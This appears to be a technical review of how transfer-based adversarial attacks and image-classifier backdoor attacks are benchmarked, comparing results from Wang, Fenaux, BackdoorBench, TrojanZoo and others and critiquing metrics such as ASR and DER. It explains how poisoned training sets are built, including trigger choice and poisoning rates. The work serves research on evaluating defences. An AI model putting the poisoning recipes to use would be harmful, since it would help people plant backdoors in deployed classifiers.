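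The rule that Wang and colleagues use makes one of their defences, an adversarially trained model, look far more vulnerable than the undefended ViT. After BIM, the adversarially trained model misclassifies 39.7% of the images, while the ViT misclassifies 7.5%. Most of the adversarially trained model's errors probably existed before any attack, since its error rate stays close to 40% under many very different weak attacks and is still 38.4% under one of the weakest. If its clean error rate is 38%, BIM fooled only about 3% of the images that the model had classified correctly.

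Fenaux and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting error rates without an attack. On average, their defended ImageNet models misclassified 28.34% of clean images and 30.04% of adversarial images generated using undefended surrogate models, so the attacks added only 1.7 percentage points to the error rate.

### How well attacks on a ResNet-50 transfer to ViTs

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings. They computed the adversarial images on a ResNet-50, unless an attack needed a different surrogate, and used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks ran for 10 iterations and targeted ones for 300.

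They test the images on four CNNs (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four ViTs (a standard ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). They also test five defences. One is the adversarially trained model, another adds random noise to the input, and the other three try to clean the image before classifying it.

The table shows the share of images that five of these models misclassified under untargeted attacks.

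| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| MIM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 31.9% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

VMI-FGSM adjusts each step using gradients from random points near the image. MEF searches for changes that keep the loss high even if the image shifts slightly, and OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations. The standard ViT is the hardest target in every row, but the strongest attacks now exceed the low transfer rates of 2021.

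Targeted attacks transfer much less well. L2T, the strongest one computed on the ResNet-50, makes the standard ViT choose the target label for 41.5% of the images, and several others succeed on fewer than 5%.

Wang and colleagues also average each attack's results over all 13 models. These include the ResNet-50 used as the surrogate, so the average partly reflects white-box strength. FGSM averages 30.3% and BIM 27.7%, but without the ResNet-50 the averages fall to 28.7% and 21.7%.

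For targeted attacks computed on several models at once, the average success rate can rank methods in the wrong order. A simple attack of this kind averages 26.2%, slightly more than the 24.8% of a newer method called RFCoA. Nearly all of the simple attack's success is on the four CNNs, which were probably its surrogates. On the four ViTs, it scores between 0.0% and 0.9%, while RFCoA scores between 0.7% and 10.6%.

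### Unfair comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that many newer attacks don't beat older ones under the same settings. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7%, but ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it score lower, including AI-FGTM at 36.3%. Several image-transforming attacks also fail to beat DEM, an earlier attack of that kind. They attribute this to missing baselines. For example, some papers compared image-transforming attacks with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

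Some of these comparisons are also unfair because the attacks use different amounts of computation. According to Li and colleagues, the variance tuning in VMI-FGSM requires 20 gradient computations per step, while AI-FGTM uses one. Wang and colleagues keep the number of steps the same but not the amount of computation, although they recommend that future papers report the amount used.

Li and colleagues compared variance tuning and two similar methods, IR and TAIG, with simple baselines. Each baseline made the same kind of random changes to the image and computed the same number of gradients, but left out the method's main idea. The baselines were stronger, so most of the methods' benefit may come from averaging gradients over altered copies of an image.

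The benchmark TA-Bench covers more than 30 methods and 25 models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. It also has a stronger starting point, found by searching for the best combination of known techniques. This combination adds noise, drops parts of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. Averaged over ten surrogates, it lowered the target models' accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% under BIM.

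Some newer methods lost their advantage when added to the stronger combination. NAA, which targets important internal features of the surrogate, was the best gradient-computation method when added to BIM, with an average target accuracy of 72.65%. Added to the stronger combination, it reached 42.60%, no better than the combination alone. FIA, a similar method, weakened the combination, raising average target accuracy to 54.14%.

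Wang and colleagues warn that two papers that both name "ResNet-50" may have used different models, because the software library torchvision now offers ResNet weights that are more robust than its older ones. They also warn that some papers test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. They recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing it.

### How the settings change the ranking

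More iterations can make an attack stronger on the surrogate but weaker on the target. One step of FGSM fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of BIM fool it on 99.6%. On the target ViT, FGSM succeeds on 11.9% of images and BIM on 7.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, as BIM adapts the image too closely to the surrogate.

The ranking also changes between untargeted attacks with 10 iterations and targeted attacks with 300. On the ViT, OPS beats L2T by 90.6% to 63.2% in the untargeted test, but L2T wins by 41.5% to 13.0% in the targeted one. Because the goal and the number of iterations change together, it's unclear from these results which is responsible. The targeted OPS results may also reflect an error or a different counting rule, since OPS scores 36% to 49% on four of the defences, where no other attack in the same table exceeds 3%.

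Changing the surrogate model can reverse which of two attacks is stronger, even when everything else stays the same. In TA-Bench's tests with BIM, FIA is stronger than NAA on a ResNet-50 surrogate, lowering the target models' average accuracy to 68.48%, compared with 70.34% for NAA. On a ViT-B surrogate, NAA is stronger, with an average target accuracy of 65.04%, compared with 76.06% for FIA.

The best surrogate can also depend on the attack. Naseer and colleagues argue that standard attacks use ViTs poorly because they consider only the class token after the last layer. Their method uses the class tokens from every layer and adds small modules that help the classifier use the earlier ones. Under ordinary MIM, images made with DeiT-T and the much larger DeiT-B fool a ResNet152 about equally often (45.56% and 44.66%). With the new method, the rates are 54.02% and 70.18%.

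Li and colleagues conclude that ViTs generally make better surrogates than traditional CNNs. Part of their evidence compares a ViT-B and a ResNet-50 using SGM, an attack that relies more on the gradients from skip connections. SGM lowers average target accuracy to 28.80% with the ViT-B as surrogate and to 31.97% with the ResNet-50. But each average excludes the surrogate itself, so the two cover different targets. On the eight targets they share, the averages are 28.65% and 29.93%, which reduces the gap from 3.2 points to 1.3. The ResNet-50 is much better against older CNNs, lowering VGG-19's accuracy to 2.72%, compared with 28.32% for the ViT-B.

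The choice of targets matters as much. TA-Bench includes methods that train a separate network to generate adversarial images. The table compares three of them with the combination of known techniques, all using a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. It shows the targets' accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
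| CDA | 35.20% | 31.50% | 57.22% | 85.08% | 90.58% | 86.98% |
| BIA | 31.26% | 19.16% | 28.40% | 91.24% | 93.90% | 91.78% |
| GAPF | 7.22% | 6.20% | 14.56% | 85.76% | 86.12% | 80.28% |
| Combined techniques | 3.10% | 7.14% | 10.22% | 49.48% | 48.46% | 50.24% |

BIA is stronger than CDA on all three older CNNs but weaker on all three ViTs. Testing only the older CNNs would also make GAPF look nearly as good as the combined techniques. The gap is larger on EfficientNetV2-M, a newer CNN, where accuracy is 47.12% under GAPF and 32.38% under the combination. On the ViTs, the gap is at least 30 points.

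The ranking of attacks can change even between two ViTs. In Wang and colleagues' results, the image-warping attack DeCoWA beats BSR, which shuffles and rotates parts of the image, by 59.8% to 54.3% on the standard ViT. On PiT, BSR beats DeCoWA by 79.9% to 63.9%, a gap far larger than the sampling error for 1,000 images.

### Defended surrogates

Most transfer benchmarks generate their adversarial images on undefended models, even when the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues tested whether this underestimates the attacker. They collected 190 models and kept the 181 that worked with all nine of their attacks, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

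The table gives the share of misclassified images, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with the median robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% |
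| ImageNet | Defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

Attacks work better when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. The strongest attack also depends on whether the surrogate is defended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, OPS is strongest with undefended surrogates and adds 4.61 percentage points to the error rate. With the defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM, another variance-tuning attack, is strongest and adds 17.19 points.

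LGV is an exception to the matching rule. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, which Fenaux and colleagues think may undo the defence. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV makes undefended targets misclassify 95.48% of images, while no other attack exceeds 33%.

A more robust surrogate doesn't necessarily produce attacks that transfer better. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates and found that the correlation between robustness and transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks. With only ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance, so these results don't rule out a moderate effect.

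Fenaux and colleagues also rank attacks differently from Wang and colleagues. On their undefended ImageNet targets, Admix, which mixes in parts of other images, causes more errors than OPS (71.09% against 67.96%). In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS beats Admix on every undefended target except the surrogate itself, including the standard ViT, where it leads by 90.6% to 32.5%. That benchmark uses different targets and a budget four times as large. Fenaux and colleagues also used the undefended surrogates named in each attack's original paper where they could, so the gap they found between Admix and OPS may be partly due to different surrogates.

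## Backdoor benchmarks and how a poisoned dataset is built

Backdoor research has no agreed poisoned dataset, whereas researchers who study transfer attacks can all download the same 1,000 competition images. Each backdoor team alters a clean dataset, usually CIFAR-10, so two papers that both report "BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 1%" may have trained and tested on different images.

BackdoorBench is the main attempt to standardise these choices. The first version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers eight attacks, nine defences and five CNNs. A larger study under the same title (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a ViT.

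### The choices behind a poisoned dataset

The table shows the 2022 settings for BadNets on CIFAR-10 from the *Supplementary Material of BackdoorBench*, along with what other teams or attacks do instead.

| Choice | BackdoorBench | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | White 3×3 square in the bottom right corner | Another patch, a faint second picture, a wave pattern, a slight warp |
| Target class | Class 0, "airplane" | Another class, or a different target for each true class |
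| Poisoning rate | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% | Any other rate, or a fixed number of images |
| Labels | Changed to "airplane" | Left correct, in a clean-label attack |
| Which images to alter | A random selection | Images that a clean model finds difficult |
| Test images with the trigger | The 9,000 that don't show airplanes | All 10,000, or only one source class |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker picks 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, pastes the square on each one and changes its label to "airplane". The other 47,500 images stay unchanged.

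Small changes to the trigger can greatly affect the results. Wu and colleagues varied the size of the square on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 10%. A single white pixel gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 64.61%, a 2×2 square 90.23% and a 5×5 square 97.87%. Clean accuracy also rose with the size of the square, from 88.81% to 93.24%. It was probably lowest with the single pixel because many ordinary photographs have a white pixel in that corner, so the network mistakes them for triggered images.

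A 3×3 square covers 0.9% of a 32×32 image but only 0.2% of a 64×64 one. Wu and colleagues enlarged the trigger for Tiny ImageNet and give this as the reason that BadNets works better there than on CIFAR-100 or GTSRB. (Their dataset table lists CIFAR-100 images as 64×64, which is almost certainly a misprint for 32×32.)

Wu and colleagues note that results often fluctuate when someone repeats an attack with a new random selection of images to alter. They compared random selection with three methods that choose images using a clean model's confidence. At a 1% poisoning rate, the best results generally came from random selection and from the method that picks images where the model's top two classes are nearly tied. At 10%, most methods performed about equally well.

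The trigger used at test time can differ from the one used in training, and the difference can raise or lower the ASR. In BackdoorBench, the Blended attack overlays a Hello Kitty image at 20% strength. A model trained with the trigger at 10% strength also responds to it at 20% or 30%, but a model trained with it at 30% responds poorly to fainter versions. An attacker can therefore hide a faint trigger in the training data and use a stronger one at test time. Papers that measure how well a trigger is hidden should report both strengths.

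Poisoned images alone are not enough to reproduce the results of some attacks. BackdoorBench classifies WaNet, which warps the image, as an attack that also controls the training process. A team that only adds warped images to an ordinary training set is testing a weaker version. This may be another reason two teams got such different ASRs for WaNet on CIFAR-10, 99.98% and 10.07%.

### What a 1% poisoning rate means

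Poisoning one percent of the training set means altering 500 images on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. A dirty-label attack relabels these images as the target class, which already has 5,000 clean training images on CIFAR-10 but only 500 on CIFAR-100. The altered images therefore make up about 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and half of it on CIFAR-100.

With $K$ equal classes and a poisoning rate $\rho$, and if all the altered images come from other classes, their share of the images with the target label is

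$$s = \frac{\rho N}{\rho N + N/K} = \frac{\rho K}{\rho K + 1}.$$

The dataset size, $N$, cancels out, so only the rate and the number of classes matter. The table shows the results for a 1% rate. Its last column gives the clean-label limit, which is the target class's share of the training set.

| Dataset | Altered images at 1% | Clean images in the target class | Altered share of the target label | Clean-label limit |
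|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5,000 | 9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1% |
| GTSRB, largest class | 392 | 2,250 | 15% | 5.7% |
| GTSRB, smallest class | 392 | 210 | 65% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 500 | 67% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1k | 12,812 | About 1,300 | 91% | 0.1% |

To match the 9% share on CIFAR-10, an attacker on ImageNet-1k would need a poisoning rate of only 0.01%, or about 128 images.

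Wu and colleagues kept the rate at 0.1% in a small ImageNet test for this reason. They didn't want the altered images to greatly outnumber the clean ones in the target class. Their results show how misleading an equal rate can be:

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Altered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 50 | 1.23% |
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 500 | 74.73% |
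| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,500 | 88.74% |
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 | 95.03% |
| BadNets | ImageNet-1k | 0.1% | About 1,281 | 75.86% |
| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 50 | 56.11% |
| Blended | ImageNet-1k | 0.1% | About 1,281 | 98.59% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, BadNets fails on CIFAR-10 but mostly succeeds on ImageNet. The number of altered images predicts the ImageNet result fairly well, since 1,281 is between the 500 and 2,500 altered images in two of the CIFAR-10 tests, and the ASR is between the ASRs of those tests. The share of target-label images that are altered predicts it less well. That share is half on ImageNet at 0.1% and on CIFAR-10 at 10%, but the ASRs are 75.86% and 95.03%. One ImageNet result isn't enough to show which matters more, especially as the images are also much larger. Papers should give the poisoning rate, the number of altered images and the size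 of the target class.

### A clean-label attack at its limit

At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack targeting the airplane class alters every airplane in the training set. The model therefore trains on no unaltered airplanes and may misclassify them at test time. If it misclassifies all of them and its accuracy on the other nine classes is unchanged, its overall accuracy falls by a tenth.

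In BackdoorBench, the SIG attack adds a wave pattern to images of the target class. The Label Consistent (LC) attack adds a patch and an adversarial change that makes the original object harder to learn.

| Model | Attack | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Nine tenths of that | Clean accuracy at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LC | 96.56% | 86.90% | 86.87% |
| ViT-B/16 | SIG | 96.56% | 86.90% | 87.01% |
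| PreAct-ResNet18 | SIG | 93.90% | 84.51% | About 84.6% |
| VGG-19 | SIG | 91.38% | 82.24% | About 81.8% |

The last two rows average five versions of SIG with different wave frequencies. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class, but losing the airplane class is the simplest explanation. A victim who checked accuracy by class would notice the loss at once, so these attacks are much less stealthy at 10% than they appear from the overall accuracy of 87%.

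### The lowest possible ASR

If images from the target class stay in the test set, even a perfect model without a backdoor has an attack success rate (ASR) equal to their share of the set. That share is 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.1% on ImageNet-1k. On GTSRB it depends on the target sign.

Call this share $q$. If a model labels all the target-class images correctly, then

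$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = q + (1-q)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{others}}, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{others}} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} - q}{1-q}.$$

A defence that leaves an ASR of 12% on all CIFAR-10 test images therefore leaves only 2.2% on the nine non-target classes. If a second team excludes the target class and reports 5%, its defence is weaker despite the lower reported ASR.

Even when target-class images are excluded, a clean model's attack success rate (ASR) is slightly above zero because the model misclassifies some other images as the target. If the model has accuracy $a$ on $K$ classes and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, its ASR is about $(1-a)/(K-1)$. For a PreAct-ResNet18 with 93.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, that is 0.7%. BadNets' ASR of 1.23% at a 0.1% poisoning rate is barely higher, so the attack had almost no effect.

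BackdoorBench appears to exclude the target class from its triggered test images. In one of its ViT tests, a defence damaged the model so badly that it gave every image the same non-target label. The model labelled 10.00% of the full test set correctly, or one class in ten, but 11.11% of the images with the trigger, or one class in nine.

### How BackdoorBench works

The 2024 study covers:

- four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet
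- four models: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16
- five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%
- 12 attacks, each tested without a defence and against 16 defences.

Wu and colleagues give four main measures, including the usual clean accuracy (C-Acc) and ASR. A third, R-Acc, is the share of triggered images that the model still labels with their true class. They call it "robust accuracy", but it is a different measure from the robust accuracy on RobustBench.

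The fourth measure, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + [\Delta_{\text{ASR}}]_+ - [\Delta_{\text{C-Acc}}]_+\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value before the defence minus the value after it, and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. DER ranges from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

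DER gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which can produce odd results. In the case of the ruined ViT, the defence cut clean accuracy from 94.58% to 10.00% and ASR from 94.11% to 0%. Its DER is (0.9411 − 0.8458 + 1) / 2 = 0.548, slightly better than the 0.5 for leaving the model alone.

A further measure from the 2024 paper, the robust improvement rate (RIR), handles this case better. It replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in R-Acc:

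$$\text{RIR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + [-\Delta_{\text{R-Acc}}]_+ - [\Delta_{\text{C-Acc}}]_+\big).$$

The ruined ViT's R-Acc rose only from 5.66% to 11.11%, so its RIR is 0.104.

DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defence was applied. BadNets at a 0.1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 has an ASR of only 1.23%, so even a perfect defence scores at most 0.506. An average DER over several poisoning rates therefore mixes tests where a defence can score well with tests where it has almost no room to improve its score.

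Wu and colleagues use R-Acc to judge whether a defence restores the correct label as well as removing the backdoor. If the defence restores the correct label on every image, ASR and R-Acc add up to 100%. They found that the sum falls furthest short on Tiny ImageNet, followed by CIFAR-100, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. This order also runs from most classes to fewest, so they conclude that restoring the correct label is harder with more classes.

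Clean accuracy explains much of this pattern. A defence that removes a backdoor completely leaves a normal model, and a normal PreAct-ResNet18 classifies only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet's test images correctly, so its ASR and R-Acc would add up to about 58%. On CIFAR-10 the sum would be about 94%. Comparing R-Acc with clean accuracy instead of with 100% would remove this effect. Clean accuracy can't explain why GTSRB, where it is 98.11%, has a larger shortfall than CIFAR-10, so the number of classes may still play some part.

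### Fixed settings

BackdoorBench runs each attack and defence with the settings recommended in its original paper, rather than tuning them separately for every dataset and model. Where a paper recommends none, Wu and colleagues look for settings that roughly reproduce a published result, then keep them for all other tests. They argue that a full search would take too much computing power and that a defender in practice wouldn't know the best settings.

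This is fair in that every method gets the same treatment, but it favours methods whose original settings suit the benchmark. A poor result may mean that a defence can't handle a certain model, or only that it needed a different learning rate.

The effect of the settings can also depend on the poisoning rate. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) treats the 1% of training images that the model learns fastest as poisoned and makes the model unlearn them. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, whatever the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.1% there are 50 poisoned images, so at least 90% of the images ABL unlearns are clean. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with five random seeds, ABL's results varied widely at low poisoning rates.

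### More poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

Without a defence, a higher poisoning rate usually gives a higher attack success rate (ASR). The same is true against most defences that try to filter out altered images, because more altered images get past the filter.

Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate against defences that fine-tune the model on clean images often rises with the poisoning rate and then drops sharply. In their study of the label-consistent (LC) attack on CIFAR-10, a model backdoored at a 5% poisoning rate already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little and the backdoor survived. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

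Their explanation is that too much poison makes the model fit clean data less well. A more specific explanation for LC is that at 10%, the attack has altered every airplane, so the model has to learn normal airplanes from the defender's clean images. That alone could explain most of the fall from 99% to 92%, and relearning the target class may be what weakens the backdoor. This wouldn't apply to dirty-label attacks such as BadNets, which leave most of the target class intact.

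ABL's results change even more sharply with LC. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 images ABL picked out were poisoned, and at 10% all of them were. A defence tested only at 10% can therefore look far better than it would against an attacker who poisons fewer images.

### The missing evaluations

The full 2024 grid would have 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 combinations of attack, defence, poisoning rate, dataset and model. Wu and colleagues report 11,492, which is 3,868 fewer. If their total also includes the 960 tests without a defence, the grid is missing 4,828 combinations.

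The main text doesn't identify the missing combinations, and the sentence that should give the total has no number. The same sentence in the January 2024 draft of *BackdoorBench* also lacks the number. The abstract of the journal version, also titled *BackdoorBench*, repeats the figure of 11,492.

Two limits that Wu and colleagues mention can account for part of the difference:

1. Clean-label attacks can't reach the higher rates on most datasets. With class 0 as the target, LC and SIG can't run at 5% or 10% on CIFAR-100, or at 1%, 5% or 10% on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. That rules out eight combinations of rate and dataset for each attack. Over four models and 16 defences, it removes 2 × 8 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 evaluations.
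2. Three defences, ANP, EP and BNP, use information from a model's batch normalisation layers. Standard ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-tiny networks have a different kind of normalisation. If Wu and colleagues skipped these cases, that removes another 3 × 2 × 12 × 5 × 4 = 1,440.

If LC and SIG are the only clean-label attacks among the 12, the two groups share 96 evaluations and together cover 2,368 of the 3,868. That would leave about 1,500 unexplained, some of which may be runs that failed or took too long.

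The 2022 paper's count of "8,000 pairs" has a similar problem. It includes every combination of eight attacks, ten defence settings (nine defences and no defence), five poisoning rates, five models and four datasets. But the supplement leaves out two defences on VGG-19 and notes that clean-label attacks may not be possible at high poisoning rates. By the same arithmetic, no more than 6,912 of the 8,000 can exist.

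Averages over the grid aren't comparable when some results are missing. For example, if a defence has no results on ViT-B/16, its average covers only CNNs, while the average for a defence tested on all four models also includes a vision transformer.

### Results on ViT-B/16

In a small ViT test in the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. They added the 3×3 square trigger to the 32×32 images before enlarging them to 224×224, so the trigger became 21×21 pixels.

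They tested three defences: plain fine-tuning on clean images (FT), ABL and Neural Cleanse (NC). NC searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to one class, and repairs the model if it finds one. The SSBA and Input-aware attacks produce a different trigger for each image. SSBA hides a short string in the picture, and Input-aware generates a visible pattern. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in percent.

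| Attack | No defence | FT | NC | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.58 / 94.11 | 42.00 / 8.81 | 36.09 / 11.12 | 10.00 / 0.00 |
| Blended | 96.47 / 99.72 | 41.36 / 7.24 | 44.92 / 3.90 | 96.88 / 99.81 |
| LC | 86.87 / 99.84 | 33.03 / 16.40 | 40.68 / 11.17 | 87.33 / 99.76 |
| SIG | 87.01 / 92.60 | 44.46 / 0.78 | 87.01 / 92.60 | 87.60 / 86.47 |
| SSBA | 96.30 / 97.58 | 45.35 / 7.62 | 46.24 / 8.17 | 96.78 / 98.22 |
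| Input-aware | 92.10 / 96.28 | 89.56 / 25.14 | 43.13 / 7.79 | 96.70 / 93.21 |

All six attacks work on the ViT, with ASRs between 92.60% and 99.84%. None of the defences works well. FT and NC usually lower the ASR but also cut the model's accuracy by about half. ABL leaves most of the backdoors in place, and against BadNets it makes the model unusable.

The low ASRs after fine-tuning (FT) mostly reflect the damage to the model. A model with 42% accuracy misclassifies 58% of images. If these mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 6% of images would be assigned to the target class even without a backdoor, which is close to the 8.81% measured for BadNets. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the backdoor along with much of what the model had learned.

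NC's result for SIG is identical to the undefended model's. NC repairs a model only if it first detects a backdoor, so it probably missed the SIG backdoor and left the model unchanged.

Wu and colleagues conclude that defences proven on CNNs may not suit ViTs, but their settings are an equally plausible cause of the poor ViT results. They used the same settings for both, including 100 epochs of fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 89.56% in the Input-aware test but below 46% in the other five, which looks more like unstable training than a property of ViTs. Repeating the tests with a lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

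The 2024 paper includes ViT-B/16 in its main grid, but its main text gives only the model's clean accuracy, which is 96.56% on CIFAR-10, 84.59% on CIFAR-100, 98.84% on GTSRB and 76.98% on Tiny ImageNet. The detailed comparison of architectures covers the three CNNs. Readers have to consult the leaderboard for backdoor results on the ViT.

### The leaderboard and the downloads

BackdoorBench's leaderboard lists the result for each pair of attack and defence, and readers must choose a dataset, model and poisoning rate before comparing results. It has no overall winner, unlike RobustBench, which ranks models by a single number.

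As of November 2025, the project's code page, SCLBD's *BackdoorBench*, still advertised a public leaderboard and future updates, and listed 16 attacks, 28 defences and eight models. The 2024 paper reports 20 attacks and 32 defences, so the page and the paper describe different versions. Anyone citing the leaderboard should give the date and code version.

The downloads may be more useful than the leaderboard. SCLBD offers packages with the poisoned training set, the triggered test set and the backdoored model. A team that tests a new defence on these files doesn't have to make any of the choices in the table of settings above. The packages are the closest thing the field has to a standard poisoned dataset, though they use BackdoorBench's own choices, such as always targeting class 0. On GTSRB, class 0 is one of the smallest classes, with only 60 test pictures.

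### Other benchmarks

TrojanZoo is the most similar alternative. According to Wu and colleagues, it has eight attacks and 14 defences, and its creators studied how the trigger's size and transparency affect an attack and whether a backdoor survives adapting the model to a new task. Wu and colleagues focus more on poisoning rates and how a model learns a backdoor during training. They also present their simpler code as an advantage, but this difference has shrunk because their 2024 version organises methods into classes, as TrojanZoo does, instead of writing each method as a series of functions, as they did in 2022.

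TrojAI, a US government research programme, supplies finished models, some clean and some backdoored, so participants don't need to poison data or train these models themselves. A defender has to tell which models are backdoored. The result is a detection rate across models, so its precision depends on how many models are tested. If a detector classifies 80 of 100 models correctly, the margin of error is about ±8 percentage points, however many images it used to examine each model. A good detection rate doesn't show that the defender can remove a backdoor.

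*TRIGS* (2023) introduced a method for detecting backdoored models and a similar collection of ViTs trained on ImageNet. The method searches for inputs that strongly activate a model's outputs, then trains a second classifier to recognise the patterns that backdoored models produce. The collection covers full-size ImageNet, which BackdoorBench's four datasets don't include. But it was made for detection, so its results aren't comparable with an ASR or a DER.

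Earlier papers had tested poisoning attacks with the same goal using different models, training methods and amounts of poison. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues ran published attacks under shared settings. They found that success depended heavily on the test setup and that some attacks didn't generalize to more realistic conditions.

Their benchmark also covers poisoning attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image. Each trained model gives a single success or failure, so measuring a success rate requires many separate training runs. With 100 runs, the margin of error at a 50% success rate is about ±10 points. A backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 can be tested on 9,000 images with one trained model, which gives a margin of about ±1 point. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

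## How backdoor defence results change with dataset and model

A defence that removes a backdoor from a ResNet on CIFAR-10 may fail on larger images or on a ViT. Abad and colleagues tested this by running a selection of published defences on three datasets and four models, alongside their survey of 183 papers.

### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues tested defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, using three CNNs (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation that works on any image. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They also ran the defences on clean models to measure any harm each one does when there is no backdoor to remove. They used the default settings from each defence's official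 code.

The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in its abstract and 15 elsewhere, probably because one of the 15 rows in its list names two methods. It reports 2,798 successful runs, but a full grid for the 13 defences in its charts would have about 3,600, so at least a fifth seem to be missing. Three of the 13 defences have no ImageNet results.

The table shows seven defences at a poisoning rate of 5%. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), in percent, averaged over models and attacks.

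| Defence | Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| PDB | Plants the defender's own backdoor during training to override the attacker's | 62.2 / 22.0 | No result |
| Metasift | Picks out training images that are probably clean | 12.2 / 47.5 | 71.1 / 0.5 |
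| Trap and Replace | Steers the backdoor into one part of the network, then replaces that part | 53.3 / 17.9 | 14.4 / 11.0 |
| I-BAU | Searches for a perturbation that acts like a trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| BadExpert | Flags images with a trigger at test time | 82.2 / 87.9 | 76.9 / 69.0 |
| Spectral Signatures | Removes training images with unusual internal features | 55.0 / 79.6 | 15.5 / 97.7 |

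With no attack and no defence, the four models average 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1k.

NAD and PDB do well on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, they keep accuracy between 92% and 99% and lower the ASR to roughly 10–18%. On CIFAR-100, their average ASRs are just over 20%. Both defences lower the ASR to 1% or less against simple patches and overlays, so the other attacks account for most of the average.

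Metasift is the only defence that works on ImageNet-1k, but it is one of the worst tested on CIFAR-100, so choosing a defence from the CIFAR-100 results would have ruled it out. On ImageNet-1k, it keeps about 71% accuracy at every poisoning rate, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 0.5% at poisoning rates up to 5% and 1.4% at 20%. On CIFAR-100, it leaves about 12% accuracy even without an attack, and an ASR of 68.3% at the highest poisoning rate.

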